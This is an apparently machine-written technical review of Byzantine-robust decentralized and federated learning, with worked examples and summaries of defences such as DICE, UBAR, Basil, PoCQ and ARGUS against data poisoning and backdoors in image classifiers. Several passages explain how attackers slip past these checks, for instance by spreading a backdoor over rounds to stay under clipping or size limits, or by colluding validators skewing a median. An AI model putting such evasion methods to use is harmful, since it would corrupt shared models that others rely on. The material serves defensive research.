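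Averaging the scores themselves has the same limitation. Suppose every score in the example has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The ordinary honest neighbour, with a true score of −0.022, has a 1.4% chance of a positive score in any one round. Averaging over n rounds divides the noise by the square root of n, so after four rounds this chance is practically zero. But averaging makes k more likely to flag the honest node with unusual data, whose true score is +0.001. At a threshold of zero, the chance that k flags it is 54% after one round, 84% after 100 and 98% after 400.

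Many robust training methods reduce noise similarly, by having each participant send a running average of its recent gradients, called momentum, instead of the latest gradient. Karimireddy and colleagues note that this reduces the noise in each participant's updates, but that the averages still differ between participants because their data do. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, proved a corresponding result for a broad class of methods in which a server combines updates with a robust rule. Without momentum, attackers can use both noise and differences in data to keep the model away from the optimum. Momentum makes the error due to noise disappear as training continues, but the error due to differences in data remains, and they proved that this remaining error is unavoidable for the methods they analysed.

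### A lower bound on the error

The problem of telling an unusual participant from a malicious one is not specific to influence scores. Suppose ten participants report to a server, which knows that one of them is malicious but not which one. Nine report data for which the best value of a single parameter is 0, and the tenth reports data for which it is 1. Two situations fit these reports equally well:

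- The tenth participant is malicious. The best value for the honest participants is 0.
- The tenth participant is honest but unusual, and one of the other nine is malicious but behaves like the rest. The honest participants are then eight with a best value of 0 and one with a best value of 1, so the best value for all of them together is 1/9, or 0.11.

The server receives the same reports in both situations, so it must give the same answer in both, and any answer is off by at least 0.056 in one of them. More training does not help because it brings no new information. An influence score measured on data from one of the nine does not help either, because the tenth participant gets the same score in both situations.

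Karimireddy and colleagues turned this kind of argument into a theorem. Let δ be the share of Byzantine participants and ζ² the average squared distance between the honest participants' gradients and their mean, which measures how heterogeneous the honest data are. For every training algorithm, there are smooth, strongly convex losses for which the final loss exceeds the optimum by at least a constant times

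δζ² / μ

where μ is the minimum curvature of the losses. The bound applies no matter how long training lasts. It is zero if there are no attackers or if the honest participants' gradients are all the same.

This is a worst-case result. For every algorithm, some combination of losses and attackers causes this much error, but many attacks are far easier to handle, such as a participant that sends huge random numbers. The theorem also concerns the quality of the model, not whether attackers can be identified. If δζ² is small, training may produce a nearly optimal model even though nobody knows who the attackers were. The theorem assumes that the server has only the participants' reports and no trusted data of its own.

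Later research tightened the bound in some respects and softened it in others. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, objected that honest gradients often don't stay within a fixed distance of their mean, even in ordinary least-squares regression. They instead allowed an average squared distance of G² plus B² times the squared size of the mean gradient. Previously, the known requirement was that fewer than half of the participants be Byzantine. Under the new assumption, the share has to be below 1/(2 + B²), which is a third if B² is 1 and a fifth if B² is 3. If f of n participants are Byzantine and their share is below this limit, the unavoidable excess loss in the worst case is at least

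f G² / (8μ (n − (2 + B²) f))

With 10 attackers among 100 participants, and G² and μ both equal to 1, this is 0.016 if B² is 0, 0.025 if B² is 3, and 0.125 if B² is 7.

Allouah and colleagues also proved that a robust version of gradient descent can keep the error to this order of magnitude. In one of their regression experiments, seven honest participants each had a single, different data point, and three participants were Byzantine. The robust method succeeded, which the older theory could not explain.

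Karimireddy and colleagues found an exception to their own bound for models with enough parameters to fit all honest participants' data at once. Every honest gradient is zero at such a model's optimum, so honest participants agree more as training proceeds and attackers become easier to spot. Training can then reach the true optimum if the differences between participants are not too large for the given share of attackers. Karimireddy and colleagues consider such models typical of realistic settings. It is less plausible that a model can fit all the honest data when those data conflict, for example when two hospitals label the same kind of image differently.

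### Attackers in sparse networks

In a network without a server, the number of attackers matters less than the mixing weight that honest nodes give them. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip* (He, Karimireddy and Jaggi, 2022) points out that a Byzantine node can send a different model over each link. A single well-connected attacker can therefore do more harm than many attackers whose links have little weight.

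They proved an impossibility result for a task simpler than training, in which every node holds the number 0 or 1 and the honest nodes have to agree on the average. In their proof, two groups of equal size, A and B, are joined by a single link. Within each group, every node is linked to every other. One Byzantine node has a link to each group. All nodes in A hold 0, and there are two possibilities for the rest of the network:

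- All nodes in B hold 0, and the Byzantine node pretends to A that it belongs to another group just like B whose nodes hold 1. The true average is 0.
- All nodes in B hold 1, and the Byzantine node pretends that it belongs to a group whose nodes hold 0. The true average is 0.5.

In both cases, A appears to be linked to one group with 0 and another with 1, so its answer is off by at least 0.25 in one of them. With 100 nodes in each group, the attacker has only 2 of about 9,900 links. The nodes in A cannot distinguish a neighbour that sends false values from one that correctly passes on the values of the nodes behind it.

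For training itself, He and colleagues proved that the error of their method, described below, stays within a constant times δζ²/γ². Here δ is the largest total weight that any honest node gives to Byzantine neighbours, and γ measures how quickly the honest nodes would reach agreement by averaging among themselves, from 0 if they are disconnected to 1 if each is linked to all the others.

The guarantee requires δ to be small compared with γ². He and colleagues' example of a safe network has a δ of 10% and a γ of 0.35, so δ/γ² is about 0.8. In the ring of five nodes, E has a weight of one third at both of its neighbours, and the honest nodes form a chain with a γ of about 0.195, so δ/γ² is almost 9. He and colleagues used only simulations to examine whether attackers can cause this much error in training, and accuracy dropped sharply as the attackers' weight grew.

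*Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* (2024) shows that, for any given connectivity among the honest nodes, there is a Byzantine weight at which every algorithm fails on some network, however much weight the honest neighbours have. It also improves an earlier guarantee for fully connected networks. With 100 honest nodes, the earlier guarantee covered about 1% attackers, and the new one covers up to 20%.

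### Why backdoors can be hard to find

*Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) studies backdoors that affect only rare inputs, such as one that makes a model classify a particular airline's planes as trucks. It proves that detecting backdoors is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

The theorem compares a neural network with a reference function that gives the correct output for every input. The network has a backdoor if the two differ on any input whose values all lie between 0 and 1. To prove that finding such a difference is hard, Wang and colleagues convert a logical formula into a network that differs from the reference function only if some assignment of true and false to the formula's variables makes it true. A method that detected every backdoor would therefore solve 3-SAT,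 the standard hard problem of deciding whether such an assignment exists.

Another of their results, on gradient-based methods, compares a network that outputs 0 everywhere with one that outputs a positive number only in a tiny region of the input space. Outside this region, both networks output 0, so the gradient is zero and doesn't indicate where the region is. Influence scores can miss a backdoor for a similar reason. In the worked example, node k's test data never activate the backdoor, so the test gradient for the third parameter is zero.

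The published proof sketch for this result mistakenly defines the tiny region as all inputs with an average of at least 1/2. If every value is random between 0 and 1, half of all inputs meet this condition. The argument works with a higher cut-off such as 3/4, because the probability that a random image of 784 pixels has an average at least that high is less than 1 in 10⁴².

Checking the size of updates offers only limited protection. The backdoored node's gradient (0.8, 0.6, 5) has a length of 5.1, compared with 1.0 for the ordinary honest node, so it would stand out. But the attacker could spread the backdoor over ten rounds, using the gradient (0.8, 0.6, 0.5) in each, which has a length of only 1.1. In some of Wang and colleagues' attacks, the attacker similarly keeps its model within a fixed distance of the one it received.

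These results do not rule out useful detectors. NP-hardness applies to a search that must be correct for every possible input, including the hardest, so a detector could still find most of the triggers attackers use in practice. Wang and colleagues leave open whether any defence can stop their attacks.

They did find that existing defences can shut out honest participants with rare data. In one experiment, the attacker and ten honest participants all had photos of the same airline's planes, which the honest participants had labelled correctly. The server used Krum, which selects the update closest to the others, and it never selected an update from any of these eleven participants.

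### Ways to reduce the errors

A receiver can improve its test data. If k's test data included a few inputs with the trigger and their correct labels, the test gradient for the third parameter would no longer be zero. If it were −0.4, the backdoored node's dot product would be 0.8 + 0.3 − 2.0 = −0.9 and its score would be +0.018, while the ordinary honest node's score would stay at −0.022. However, k would have to know or find the trigger. To judge the children's clinic fairly, k would also need some children's records.

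The lower bounds do not apply to a server with trusted, representative test data. Ruan and colleagues explicitly exclude methods that use it from their analysis, and note that such data is often unavailable. In decentralized learning, every node has some data it trusts, but the data may represent only that node.

Relative scores deal with some of the problems of a fixed threshold. Besides the mixing weight, node k can divide each score by the learning rate and the lengths of the two gradients. The result measures only how well the gradients' directions agree, from −1 (opposite) to 1 (the same). In the example, it is 0.98 for the ordinary honest node, −0.12 for the one with unusual data, −0.99 for the one with flipped labels and 0.19 for the backdoored one. This makes the four much easier to tell apart, but the backdoored node stands out only because most of its gradient concerns a parameter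 that the test data don't measure. An honest node with rare data could look the same, and an attacker that spreads the backdoor over ten rounds would reach 0.88. Ranking neighbours against each other has a further drawback, because a node that always excludes its worst neighbour will exclude one even when all of them are honest.

Several receivers can also pool their judgements of the same sender. For a receiver with the test gradient (0.5, 1, 0), the honest node with unusual data scores −0.004, which is helpful, while the node with flipped labels scores +0.010, which is still harmful. Suppose three receivers apply the test from the base-rate calculation and decide by majority. If their errors are independent, they flag 49 of the 50 attackers and only 7 honest participants. If all three lack the same kind of data, they make the same mistakes and voting doesn't help. Pooling also requires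 enough honest receivers. ARGUS, the backdoor defence by Biswas and colleagues, relies on confirmation from a sender's other neighbours and assumes that every node has a minimum number of honest neighbours.

Finally, a node can limit the effect of every neighbour without deciding who is malicious. In ClippedGossip, by He and colleagues, a node compares each received model with its own and reduces any difference above a set limit to that limit. If node A in the ring used a limit of 0.3, it would treat E's value of 4.0 as 1.3 and end the round at 1.17 instead of 2.07. An honest neighbour with an unusual value of 1.6 would also count as 1.3, so A would still learn something from it. However, a backdoor that grows slowly can stay below the limit.

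Lie He and colleagues compared clipping with stricter defences in a network without attackers. The network had two groups joined by a single link, one with images of the digits 0 to 4 and the other with 5 to 9. One of the stricter defences was MOZI, later renamed UBAR, in which each node tests the models it receives on its own data and keeps only those that perform well. With MOZI and two other defences, the models in the first group reached only 50% accuracy because their nodes discarded everything from the second group. With clipping, they did as well as with plain averaging.

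## Peer-to-peer simulations with corrupted data and updates

Zhu and colleagues tested whether DICE can detect a bad neighbour by simulating a network of 32 nodes, each with five neighbours. Every plot of the results shows one neighbour that trained on corrupted data and four that trained on normal data. Each node held 512 CIFAR-10 images and trained for five passes over them.

The researchers corrupted the data in two ways. In six settings, they flipped labels at random, combining batch sizes of 16, 64 and 128 with learning rates of 0.1 and 0.01. In three others, they added random noise with a variance of 100 to every input value, using a learning rate of 0.1 for batches of 16 and 128 and 0.01 for batches of 64. Runs lasted 20 to 160 training steps, depending on the batch size.

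Zhu and colleagues conclude that most of the corrupted neighbours are readily detectable from their proximal influence, but they don't say how many were not, or in which settings. They show the scores only in plots and give no threshold, detection rate or false positive rate. The plots support the claim that corrupted neighbours often score differently, but they aren't enough to estimate how many honest neighbours a node would lose by acting on the scores.

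It is also unclear how many of the 32 nodes had corrupted data. The nodes cannot all have had exactly one corrupted neighbour, because each corrupted node sends its model to five others and 32 is not a multiple of five. If only one node was corrupted, 26 honest nodes had no corrupted neighbour. If every node had to drop its highest-scoring neighbour, these 26 would each drop an honest one, while at most five nodes would drop the corrupted one.

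### Which scores count as suspicious

Zhu and colleagues treat high scores as suspicious in the main text, but in the appendix they treat both unusually high and unusually low scores as suspicious. They don't explain the difference, but noisy inputs may be the reason. Such inputs can produce large gradients in more or less random directions, so the product with the test gradient can have either sign.

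In the earlier example, node k has a test gradient of (1, 0.5, 0). A neighbour with noisy data and the gradient (−6, 4, 0) would score +0.08, but another such neighbour with the gradient (6, −4, 0) would score −0.08 and look almost four times as helpful as the ordinary honest neighbour. Only the appendix's rule could catch the second noisy neighbour, but it might also flag an honest neighbour with exceptionally useful data, such as one with the gradient (2, 1, 0) and a score of −0.05.

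Both kinds of corruption were probably severe. Noise with a variance of 100 has a standard deviation of 10, whereas researchers usually rescale image data to a standard deviation of about 1. If Zhu and colleagues did so, the noise almost completely hid the pictures. They don't describe a test in which the honest nodes had different kinds of data, so the experiment doesn't show whether DICE can tell a corrupted node from an honest one with unusual data.

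They don't state what share of the labels they flipped either, and this share can decide the sign of the score. Suppose a node replaces a share s of its labels with random ones from ten classes. One random label in ten is right by chance, so a share of 1 − 0.9s of all its labels is correct. Training on this data pulls a model towards giving the right class about that probability. As long as the receiver's model is less confident than that, the corrupted node still improves it and gets a negative score. The score turns positive only when the model's probability for the right class exceeds

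1 − 0.9s

If the node replaces all its labels, the limit is 10%, so the score is positive as soon as the model does better than guessing. The limit is 55% if it replaces half and 82% if it replaces a fifth. This calculation assumes for simplicity that the model is equally confident about every image and spreads the remaining probability evenly over the wrong classes. But it suggests that a node with half its labels wrong could appear helpful early in training, when a small network still has low confidence on most CIFAR-10 images.

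### The scenario on the project page

On the project page, Zhu and colleagues describe a network of 50 nodes in which five malicious ones train on wrong labels, such as cats labelled as dogs. Each honest node computes the proximal influence of its neighbours and cuts off those that raise its loss. According to the page, the five attackers become isolated within a few rounds and the network recovers.

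The page gives no measurements for this scenario, and no experiment in the paper matches it. The paper's tests used 32 nodes and random label changes, and showed one corrupted neighbour per receiver. Zhu and colleagues scored these neighbours but reported no test in which nodes cut them off. Isolating the five attackers is therefore an expected use of DICE, not an experimental result.

Detection may also be harder in the scenario than in the experiment. If a node has equal numbers of images from ten classes and mislabels only the cats, nine tenths of its labels are correct. By the same simplified calculation, its score on test data from all classes stays negative until the receiver's model gives the right class a probability above 90%. A receiver could find the problem earlier by computing a separate score on its cat images, but it would have to know that cats were the target.

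If nodes permanently excluded any neighbour after a single score on the harmful side of zero, honest nodes would lose about a quarter of their honest neighbours within 20 rounds, at the 1.4% error rate from the earlier noise example. Summing the scores over all rounds, as the page's formula does, would prevent most of these random errors.

### Corruption that averaging can absorb

A network can sometimes stay accurate without identifying its corrupted nodes. Suppose 30% of the nodes have entirely random labels and all nodes have equal weight. Across the network, 73% of the labels are then correct, and each of the nine wrong classes appears on 3% of the images. A model that learned these proportions perfectly would still rank the right class first for every image. Its lower confidence would increase its loss but leave its accuracy unchanged.

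Systematic errors do more damage than random ones, but averaging can also absorb some of them. If 30% of the nodes label all their cats as dogs and the other 70% label theirs correctly, "cat" remains the most common label for a cat. This changes once the mislabelled cats outnumber the correctly labelled ones, which can happen with few attackers if most honest nodes have no cat pictures. It can also happen locally in a sparse network, around nodes that give the attackers a lot of weight. In practice, models trained on few images partly memorise wrong labels, so they lose some accuracy even when most labels are right.

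Zhu and colleagues don't report the receivers' accuracy with and without the corrupted neighbour, so their experiment doesn't show whether excluding it would have improved the model. Excluding the neighbour also removes a source of training data, which matters if many of its labels are correct.

Averaging offers no such protection against a node that sends arbitrary parameters. In *Byzantine-resilient Decentralized Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved that a single attacker can shift any other node's model by any amount. The attacker multiplies the intended shift by the number of models averaged at each node along the path, including the target. In the ring of five, E would have to add nine times the intended shift to its own model to reach B, two hops away. If every node had 12 neighbours, the factor for two hops would be 13 × 13 = 169. The proof assumes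 a single path to the target and ignores the training in between. Other paths and training would change how large the attacker's value must be, but an attacker that can send any number can compensate.

### Filtering by distance and then by loss

Guo and colleagues designed UBAR, the method that Lie He and colleagues later tested under its earlier name MOZI, to stop such attacks. In each round, a node filters the models it receives in four steps:

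1. It measures how far each model is from its own and keeps a fixed share of the closest ones. In the experiments the share was 40%.
2. It computes the loss of each remaining model on the training images it has just drawn, and keeps those whose loss is no higher than that of its own model.
3. If no model passes, it keeps the one with the lowest loss.
4. It averages the models it has kept, combines the result with its own model (half and half in the experiments) and applies its own training step.

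In the ring, node A holds 1.0 and receives 1.2 from B and 4.0 from E. If A keeps the closer half of its neighbours, the distance filter removes E. B's loss is 0.04 and A's own loss is 0, so B fails the loss test, but A still uses B's model because no better one is left. A then averages 1.0 and 1.2 to get 1.1, compared with 2.07 under plain averaging.

UBAR's loss test is related to an influence score, but it measures whether a neighbour's model is better than the receiver's own, whereas a leave-one-out score measures whether adding that model improves the average. Suppose A held 1.05 and a neighbour held 0.92. The neighbour's loss of 0.0064 would exceed A's 0.0025, so its model would fail the test. But their average, 0.985, has a loss of only 0.0002, so the neighbour would count as helpful under a leave-one-out score.

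Guo and colleagues tested UBAR on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 with 30 honest nodes and enough attackers to make up 10%, 30% or 50% of the network. Any two nodes had a 40% chance of being linked. The attackers sent random parameters, reversed the sign of their parameters or used a more sophisticated attack from Mhamdi and colleagues, in which attackers see the other nodes' models and construct a harmful one close to them. The researchers measured the lowest accuracy among the honest nodes. UBAR trained a correct model in every case. When half the nodes were attackers, all the rival defences failed against sign reversal and the sophisticated attack.

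We can't be certain how much of this protection comes from the loss test, because Guo and colleagues did not run either filter without the other. They designed the distance filter to stop simple attacks and to leave fewer models for the slower loss test, and they credit the loss test with stopping the sophisticated attack. The rival defences, which all compare parameters and don't measure loss, failed against that attack. But they also differ from UBAR in comparing the received models with one another rather than with the receiver's own model, so the lack of a loss test may not be the only reason they failed.

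The design gives some support to this explanation. A node with 12 neighbours passes about five models to the loss test. If six of the neighbours are attackers whose models are closer to the receiver's than the honest neighbours' models are, they can take all five places. If all five models are worse than the receiver's own, the loss test can reject four of them, but the third step still accepts the least bad one.

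Guo and colleagues don't report detection or false positive rates, and all nodes in their experiments had data from the same distribution. The loss test works best in that case, because a model that is good for one honest node is also good for the others. That was not true in the network Lie He and colleagues tested, which had two groups of nodes with different digits. Filtering took 0.55 seconds per round, compared with 0.04 seconds for the training step, although two competing methods took 4.36 and 16.22 seconds.

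### Choosing the best of several models

*Basil* (Elkordy, Prakash and Avestimehr, 2021) uses only the loss test. The nodes agree on a random order around a ring and train one after another. Each node stores the latest models from several nodes before it and selects the one with the lowest loss on a sample of its own data. It then trains that model further and sends the result to the same number of nodes after it. Because the node selects one model instead of averaging several, a bad model it rejects has no effect on the result.

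The selection can succeed only if at least one of the stored models comes from an honest node. If b nodes are malicious, storing b + 1 models guarantees this. Fewer are usually enough because the nodes are in random order. With 100 nodes, 33 of them malicious, Elkordy and colleagues stored ten models. The probability that ten malicious nodes are consecutive anywhere on the ring is then at most about 0.05%. Storing more models makes the method safer but slows learning, because a node more often selects an older model and loses the training done since.

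In this network, Basil's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 16 percentage points higher than UBAR's when the attackers sent random parameters and all nodes had similar data. Basil needed about 100 rounds to match UBAR's best accuracy in 500. But it also learned much faster than UBAR and plain averaging without attackers. On Basil's ring, each node continues the training of the nodes before it, whereas UBAR's nodes train in parallel and then average their models, so part of the 16-point difference probably comes from the order of training rather than better protection.

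However, when each node had images of only one class, both UBAR and Basil failed with attackers present. Elkordy and colleagues explain that a node cannot tell whether a high loss comes from a malicious sender or from a sender trained on another class. UBAR failed even without attackers, because its nodes rejected almost every model except their own.

Elkordy and colleagues solved this problem by letting nodes share a small part of their data before training. Each of the 100 nodes anonymously passed 25 of its 500 images (5%) to the others, which added about 4% to the communication needed for training. With the shared images, Basil withstood random parameters and randomly reversed signs, but UBAR's accuracy remained low.

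The shared images gave each node a fairer test, but the nodes also trained on them, so the experiment does not show which of the two effects kept Basil from failing. Because sharing is anonymous, a malicious node could contribute wrongly labelled images that the others would be unable to trace. Elkordy and colleagues present the sharing scheme as protection against software and hardware faults. Nodes can use it only if they have some images they are willing to reveal.

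### Judging updates without test data

Hospitals may be unable to share even 5% of their records. *PoCQ* (Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury, 2026) introduces a method called "proof of contribution quality", in which peers judge an update by comparing it with other updates, so they need no test data. There is no central server, but the participants share a model and a public ledger, and small committees of validators vote on each update.

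At the start of each round, every participant commits to its update by publishing a hash of it and the length of the change in each of the model's weight matrices. The hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the update. The network in the experiments, which had about 1.66 million parameters, had four weight matrices, so each participant published four lengths. Participants send their updates to their validators only after everyone has committed, so an attacker cannot adapt its update to those of the honest participants in the same round.

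A validator then applies two tests, using the other updates it holds as a reference:

- Size. For each matrix, the validator divides the length of the change by the median length in the reference updates. If the ratio is too high or too low in several matrices, the update fails. A deviation in a single matrix can be due to unusual data.
- Direction. The validator computes the cosine between the update and the median of the reference updates, the same measure of agreement from −1 to 1 as in the earlier comparison of gradients. The update fails if the cosine is below a limit set slightly under zero.

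Suppose the validator's reference updates all have length 1 and point in the same direction as the ordinary honest neighbour's update in the earlier example, (0.8, 0.6, 0). The table below compares the four kinds of neighbour with this reference and includes an extra row for the backdoor spread over ten rounds. For simplicity, the lengths are for whole updates, not individual matrices.

| Sender | Cosine | Length relative to median |
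|---|---|---|
| Honest, ordinary data | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Honest, unusual data | 0.06 | 0.4 |
| Flipped labels | −0.95 | 0.6 |
| Backdoor | 0.20 | 5.1 |
| Backdoor spread over ten rounds | 0.89 | 1.1 |

The direction test passes the honest node with unusual data, which a DICE threshold of zero would flag, and flags the node with flipped labels. The size test would probably flag the large backdoor, but it could also penalize the honest node with unusual data for its short update. The slow backdoor looks normal in both tests. PoCQ measures how far an update deviates from the others, not how much harm it does, so an attacker who stays close to the honest updates can pass.

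### Colluding validators

A group of validators could also agree to reject a rival's good updates. To expose such votes, Abed and colleagues require validators to publish the length ratios and the cosine behind every vote. Any participant can recompute the size test, because the lengths are public and everyone can work out which updates a validator received. Validators are permanently excluded if their votes contradict their published values or if a challenge shows those values to be false.

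The direction test is harder to check because it requires the full updates. Only a participant whose update was rejected may challenge the result, and the validator must then disclose the updates it used. This deters false rejections but not false approvals, because an accomplice who benefits from a falsely reported cosine has no reason to challenge it and nobody else is allowed to.

Colluders can also influence the reference. If more than half of a validator's reference updates come from attackers, the attackers can control the median, and an honest update may fail both tests. Recomputing the validator's vote would confirm it, because the validator followed the rules. The number of colluders the method can tolerate therefore depends on how many updates each validator holds and who sent them.

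Penalties depend on the strength of the evidence. Only violations provable from the ledger, such as a false vote or an exact copy of someone else's update, lead to permanent exclusion. A participant whose updates repeatedly fail the tests loses reputation and is suspended for 5 rounds, with later suspensions lasting 10, 20 and 40 rounds. Abed and colleagues chose suspension because honest participants with unusual data can fail the tests too. Free-riders escape detection if they change a copied update but keep its length the same.

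### What PoCQ's detection figures mean

Abed and colleagues tested PoCQ on images of colon tissue from nine classes, with five attacks that altered the updates directly. Two were simple, random noise and reversed signs, and three were designed to stay within the range that defences accept. They compared PoCQ with two earlier systems, VBFL and LBFL, whose validators judge updates by accuracy on their private data. The figures in the abstract are for precision, the share of flagged updates or participants that are really malicious:

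- For single updates, PoCQ's average precision was 206% higher than that of the best earlier system when participants had similar data, and 49% higher when their data differed.
- For participants, its precision was 106% higher when their data differed.

Since precision cannot exceed 100%, these gains also limit how precise the earlier systems can have been. With similar data, at most 33% of the updates flagged by the best earlier system were malicious. With different data, at most 67% of the flagged updates and 49% of the flagged participants were malicious. If the comparison is fair, votes based on accuracy were poor at identifying malicious behavior in these tests, perhaps partly because three of the attacks were designed to look normal.

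The gains are less informative about how well PoCQ itself performs, because a method that tripled a precision of 10% would still be wrong in 70% of the cases it flagged. Precision also does not measure how many attackers escape. A method that finds one attacker out of ten and flags nobody else has a precision of 100% but a detection rate of 10%. The comparison also excluded methods that give validators a common, trusted test set, because Abed and colleagues designed PoCQ for settings without one.

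PoCQ's validators took half as long as those of the earlier system LBFL and 92% less time than those of VBFL, another earlier system, whose validators retrain the models they judge. A PoCQ validator computes only four lengths and one cosine per update, though it must disclose complete updates if a vote is disputed.

### Reported detection results

| Method and attack | Share of attackers | Differences in honest data | Detection rate | False positive rate |
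|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICE, random label flips | 1 of 5 neighbours | not stated | not reported ("most") | not reported |
| DICE, noise on inputs | 1 of 5 neighbours | not stated | not reported ("most") | not reported |
| DICE project page, swapped labels | 5 of 50 nodes | not stated | scenario without data | scenario without data |
| UBAR, three attacks on parameters | 10%, 30%, 50% | none | not reported | not reported |
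| Basil, random parameters, reversed signs and a hidden attack | 33 of 100 nodes | none | results given as accuracy | results given as accuracy |
| Basil, random parameters and reversed signs | 33 of 100 nodes | one class per node | results given as accuracy | results given as accuracy |
| PoCQ, five attacks on updates | varied | none | abstract gives only precision, 206% above best rival | not in abstract |
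| PoCQ, five attacks on updates | varied | moderate | abstract gives only precision, 49% above best rival for updates and 106% for participants | not in abstract |

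## Backdoor experiments

Tests on clean data can miss a backdoor because the data don't contain its trigger. To detect one, a defender can search the received models for a trigger, start from an input that the backdoor has already caused a model to misclassify, or test how models respond to random inputs. Researchers have tried all three, but only the second uses an influence score.

### How far one attacker's backdoor spreads

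Biswas and colleagues first tested a network with no defence. Its 16 nodes, each with three neighbours, learned to classify CIFAR-10 images, and each held a different mix of classes. A single malicious node raised the average attack success rate above 60% among the honest nodes and above 80% among its direct neighbours.

The researchers then had the honest nodes reject a fixed share of the attacker's updates. The attack's success rate still reached 55% when the nodes rejected half of them and 34% when they rejected three quarters. In another run, the attacker stopped after 100 rounds. The success rate fell by only 30 percentage points over the next 80 rounds and rose quickly once the attack resumed. A node that detects most of the bad updates therefore still has to block their sender, preferably early.

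### Comparing suspected triggers

In ARGUS, the defence by Biswas and colleagues, a node checks each received model in three steps:

1. Search. For each class, the node looks for a small pattern that makes the model assign this class to images of other classes. It tests the pattern on a few of its own images, at most one per class. If a pattern works on more than half of them, the node flags the update.
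2. Comparison. The node asks the sender's other neighbours, which have received the same model, whether they found a pattern too.
3. Decision. The node rejects the update only if enough of these neighbours found a similar pattern. In most experiments, one was enough.

The comparison works because a real trigger is a property of the model, so neighbours with different data should all find roughly the same pattern. A false alarm depends on the data of the node that raises it, so two neighbours usually find unrelated patterns. To decide how similar two patterns must be, Biswas and colleagues generated 10,000 pairs of random patterns and set the limit so that only 1% of the pairs exceeded it. This calculation requires no training data or knowledge of the real trigger.

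Without the comparison, nodes rejected far too many updates. In a test with two attackers among the 16 nodes, about 14% of the updates that honest nodes received were malicious. Nodes that relied on their own search rejected 82% of all updates when the data differed strongly, so they must have rejected at least 79% of the honest ones. Accuracy was 13 points below that of an ideal defence given the attackers' identities. Even when all nodes had similar data, they rejected 43.5% of all updates, including at least a third of the honest ones. The comparison reduced the rejection rate for strongly different data from 82% to 14%, about the share that was malicious.

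### What ARGUS achieved

Biswas and colleagues compared ARGUS with three other defences in a network of 16 nodes, two of them malicious. Multi-Krum, a variant of Krum, discards the updates that lie furthest from the others. A clipping defence by Syros and colleagues limits the size of updates, and BADFL corrects a node's parameters after local training. FEMNIST is a dataset of characters handwritten by many people. The table gives accuracy on clean images, then the attack success rate, both in percent.

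| Defence | CIFAR-10, strongly different data | CIFAR-10, moderately different data | FEMNIST | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal (knows the attackers) | 48.4 / 0.1 | 54.7 / 0.1 | 73.5 / 0.0 | 48.2 / 0.0 |
| None | 35.3 / 78.0 | 43.2 / 72.4 | 69.4 / 99.8 | 28.3 / 46.9 |
| BADFL | 30.4 / 50.4 | 37.4 / 45.7 | 69.2 / 99.8 | 27.1 / 45.6 |
| Clipping | 31.0 / 29.3 | 38.4 / 24.9 | 68.0 / 57.7 | 20.0 / 9.4 |
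| Multi-Krum | 41.5 / 17.8 | 47.4 / 15.1 | 73.2 / 0.0 | 37.3 / 0.0 |
| ARGUS | 45.6 / 6.9 | 53.3 / 1.7 | 72.8 / 0.0 | 43.3 / 0.0 |

ARGUS was 0.7 to 4.9 points less accurate than the ideal defence. It outperformed Multi-Krum mainly when honest nodes had different data. When all nodes had similar CIFAR-10 images, both defences reached 65.0% accuracy, but the backdoor's success rate was 0.1% under Multi-Krum and 1.6% under ARGUS. The attackers' models had drifted away from the honest ones, and a distance test like Multi-Krum's finds such outliers easily when the honest models are close together.

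The attack in these experiments also reduced accuracy on clean data. Without a defence, it lowered accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 54.7% to 43.2% in the moderate setting, and accuracy on Tiny ImageNet by almost 20 points. A score based on clean test data might therefore have flagged some of these attackers, but Biswas and colleagues did not test this. ARGUS is not an influence score, because it searches a model for a trigger rather than estimating how an update changed the receiver's loss. The three rival defences are not influence scores either, so the results provide no evidence for or against DICE.

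Accuracy can also remain high when nodes reject many honest updates. With eight triggers on CIFAR-10, nodes rejected only 0.7 to 2.4% of honest updates. On FEMNIST they rejected 27 to 40%, yet accuracy stayed within about one point of the ideal defence. False rejections matter because they can lead a node to eject an honest neighbour permanently. In the experiments, a neighbour came under suspicion after two confirmed rejections in a row, and one more within the next three rounds led to ejection. Biswas and colleagues measured an error rate of 1.1% on CIFAR-10 and calculate that, at this rate, the chance of ejecting a given honest neighbour within 50 rounds is at most 0.02%. At a rate of 30%, independent errors would lead to ejection after about 25 rounds on average, and the FEMNIST runs lasted 80 rounds.

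### When honest neighbours are missing

ARGUS requires every node to have at least one more honest neighbour than the number of confirmations needed. Otherwise, an attacker's other neighbours may be accomplices who deny having found anything. Biswas and colleagues tested what happens when this condition fails:

- In a network with four attackers, one honest node was the only honest neighbour of an attacker. The attack success rate on its model was 15.8%, compared with an average of 5.4%. Its honest neighbours rejected the infected updates it sent, so the damage did not spread.
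- On a ring with two attackers side by side, the two honest nodes next to them had no honest witness. Their success rates reached 48.5%, against 5.7% for the other honest nodes.
- In a fully connected network, four of eight nodes were malicious. The researchers required three confirmations so that attackers could not easily frame an honest node. As a result, nodes detected only 16.4% of the malicious updates, and the success rate was 26%.

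Neighbours may also eject an honest node that picks up a backdoor before they have ejected the attacker, because its own updates then carry the trigger. Biswas and colleagues intend such nodes to be ejected, because backdoors persist for many rounds.

ARGUS also withstood attackers who kept moving the trigger, limiting their success rate to 1.7%. But its search covers only small patterns added to an image, not backdoors that respond to natural features, such as a particular kind of object. The hardness result for backdoor detection makes it unlikely that any method will find every trigger. ARGUS added almost nothing to the traffic, but its search made each round take 3.7 to 9 times as long, and the search time grows with the number of classes.

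### Influence on a known target

*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2024) uses an input that triggers the backdoor to find the participants responsible. Its method, FLForensics, begins after training, when someone has noticed that the finished model misclassifies the input and suspects an attack.

The server stores the global model and all participants' updates in some of the training rounds, called checkpoints. It then computes a score for each participant i:

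score(i) = −Σ α(t) ∇L(target, t) · g(i, t)

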